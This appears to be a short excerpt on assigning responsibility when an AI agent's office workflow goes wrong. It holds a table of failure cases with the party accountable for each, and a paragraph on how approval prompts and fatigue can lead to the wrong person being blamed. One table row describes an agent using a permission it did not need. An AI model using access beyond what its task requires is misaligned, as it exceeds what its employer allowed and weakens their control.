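|---|---|---|
| The clerk gave the wrong instruction | The request | The clerk |
| The agent misread a clear PDF | The observation and the action | The AI developer, or the employer by checking drafts |
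| The agent used a permission it did not need | The action and the account's settings | The employer |
| The form saved the invoice twice after a delay | The result | The software vendor |

Approval records need careful reading because they can make it easy to blame the wrong person. A record may show that a clerk clicked "Allow" on the wrong entry. If that was her three-hundredth prompt of the day and the prompt did not show the amount, the employer and the AI developer had given her little chance of noticing the mistake.
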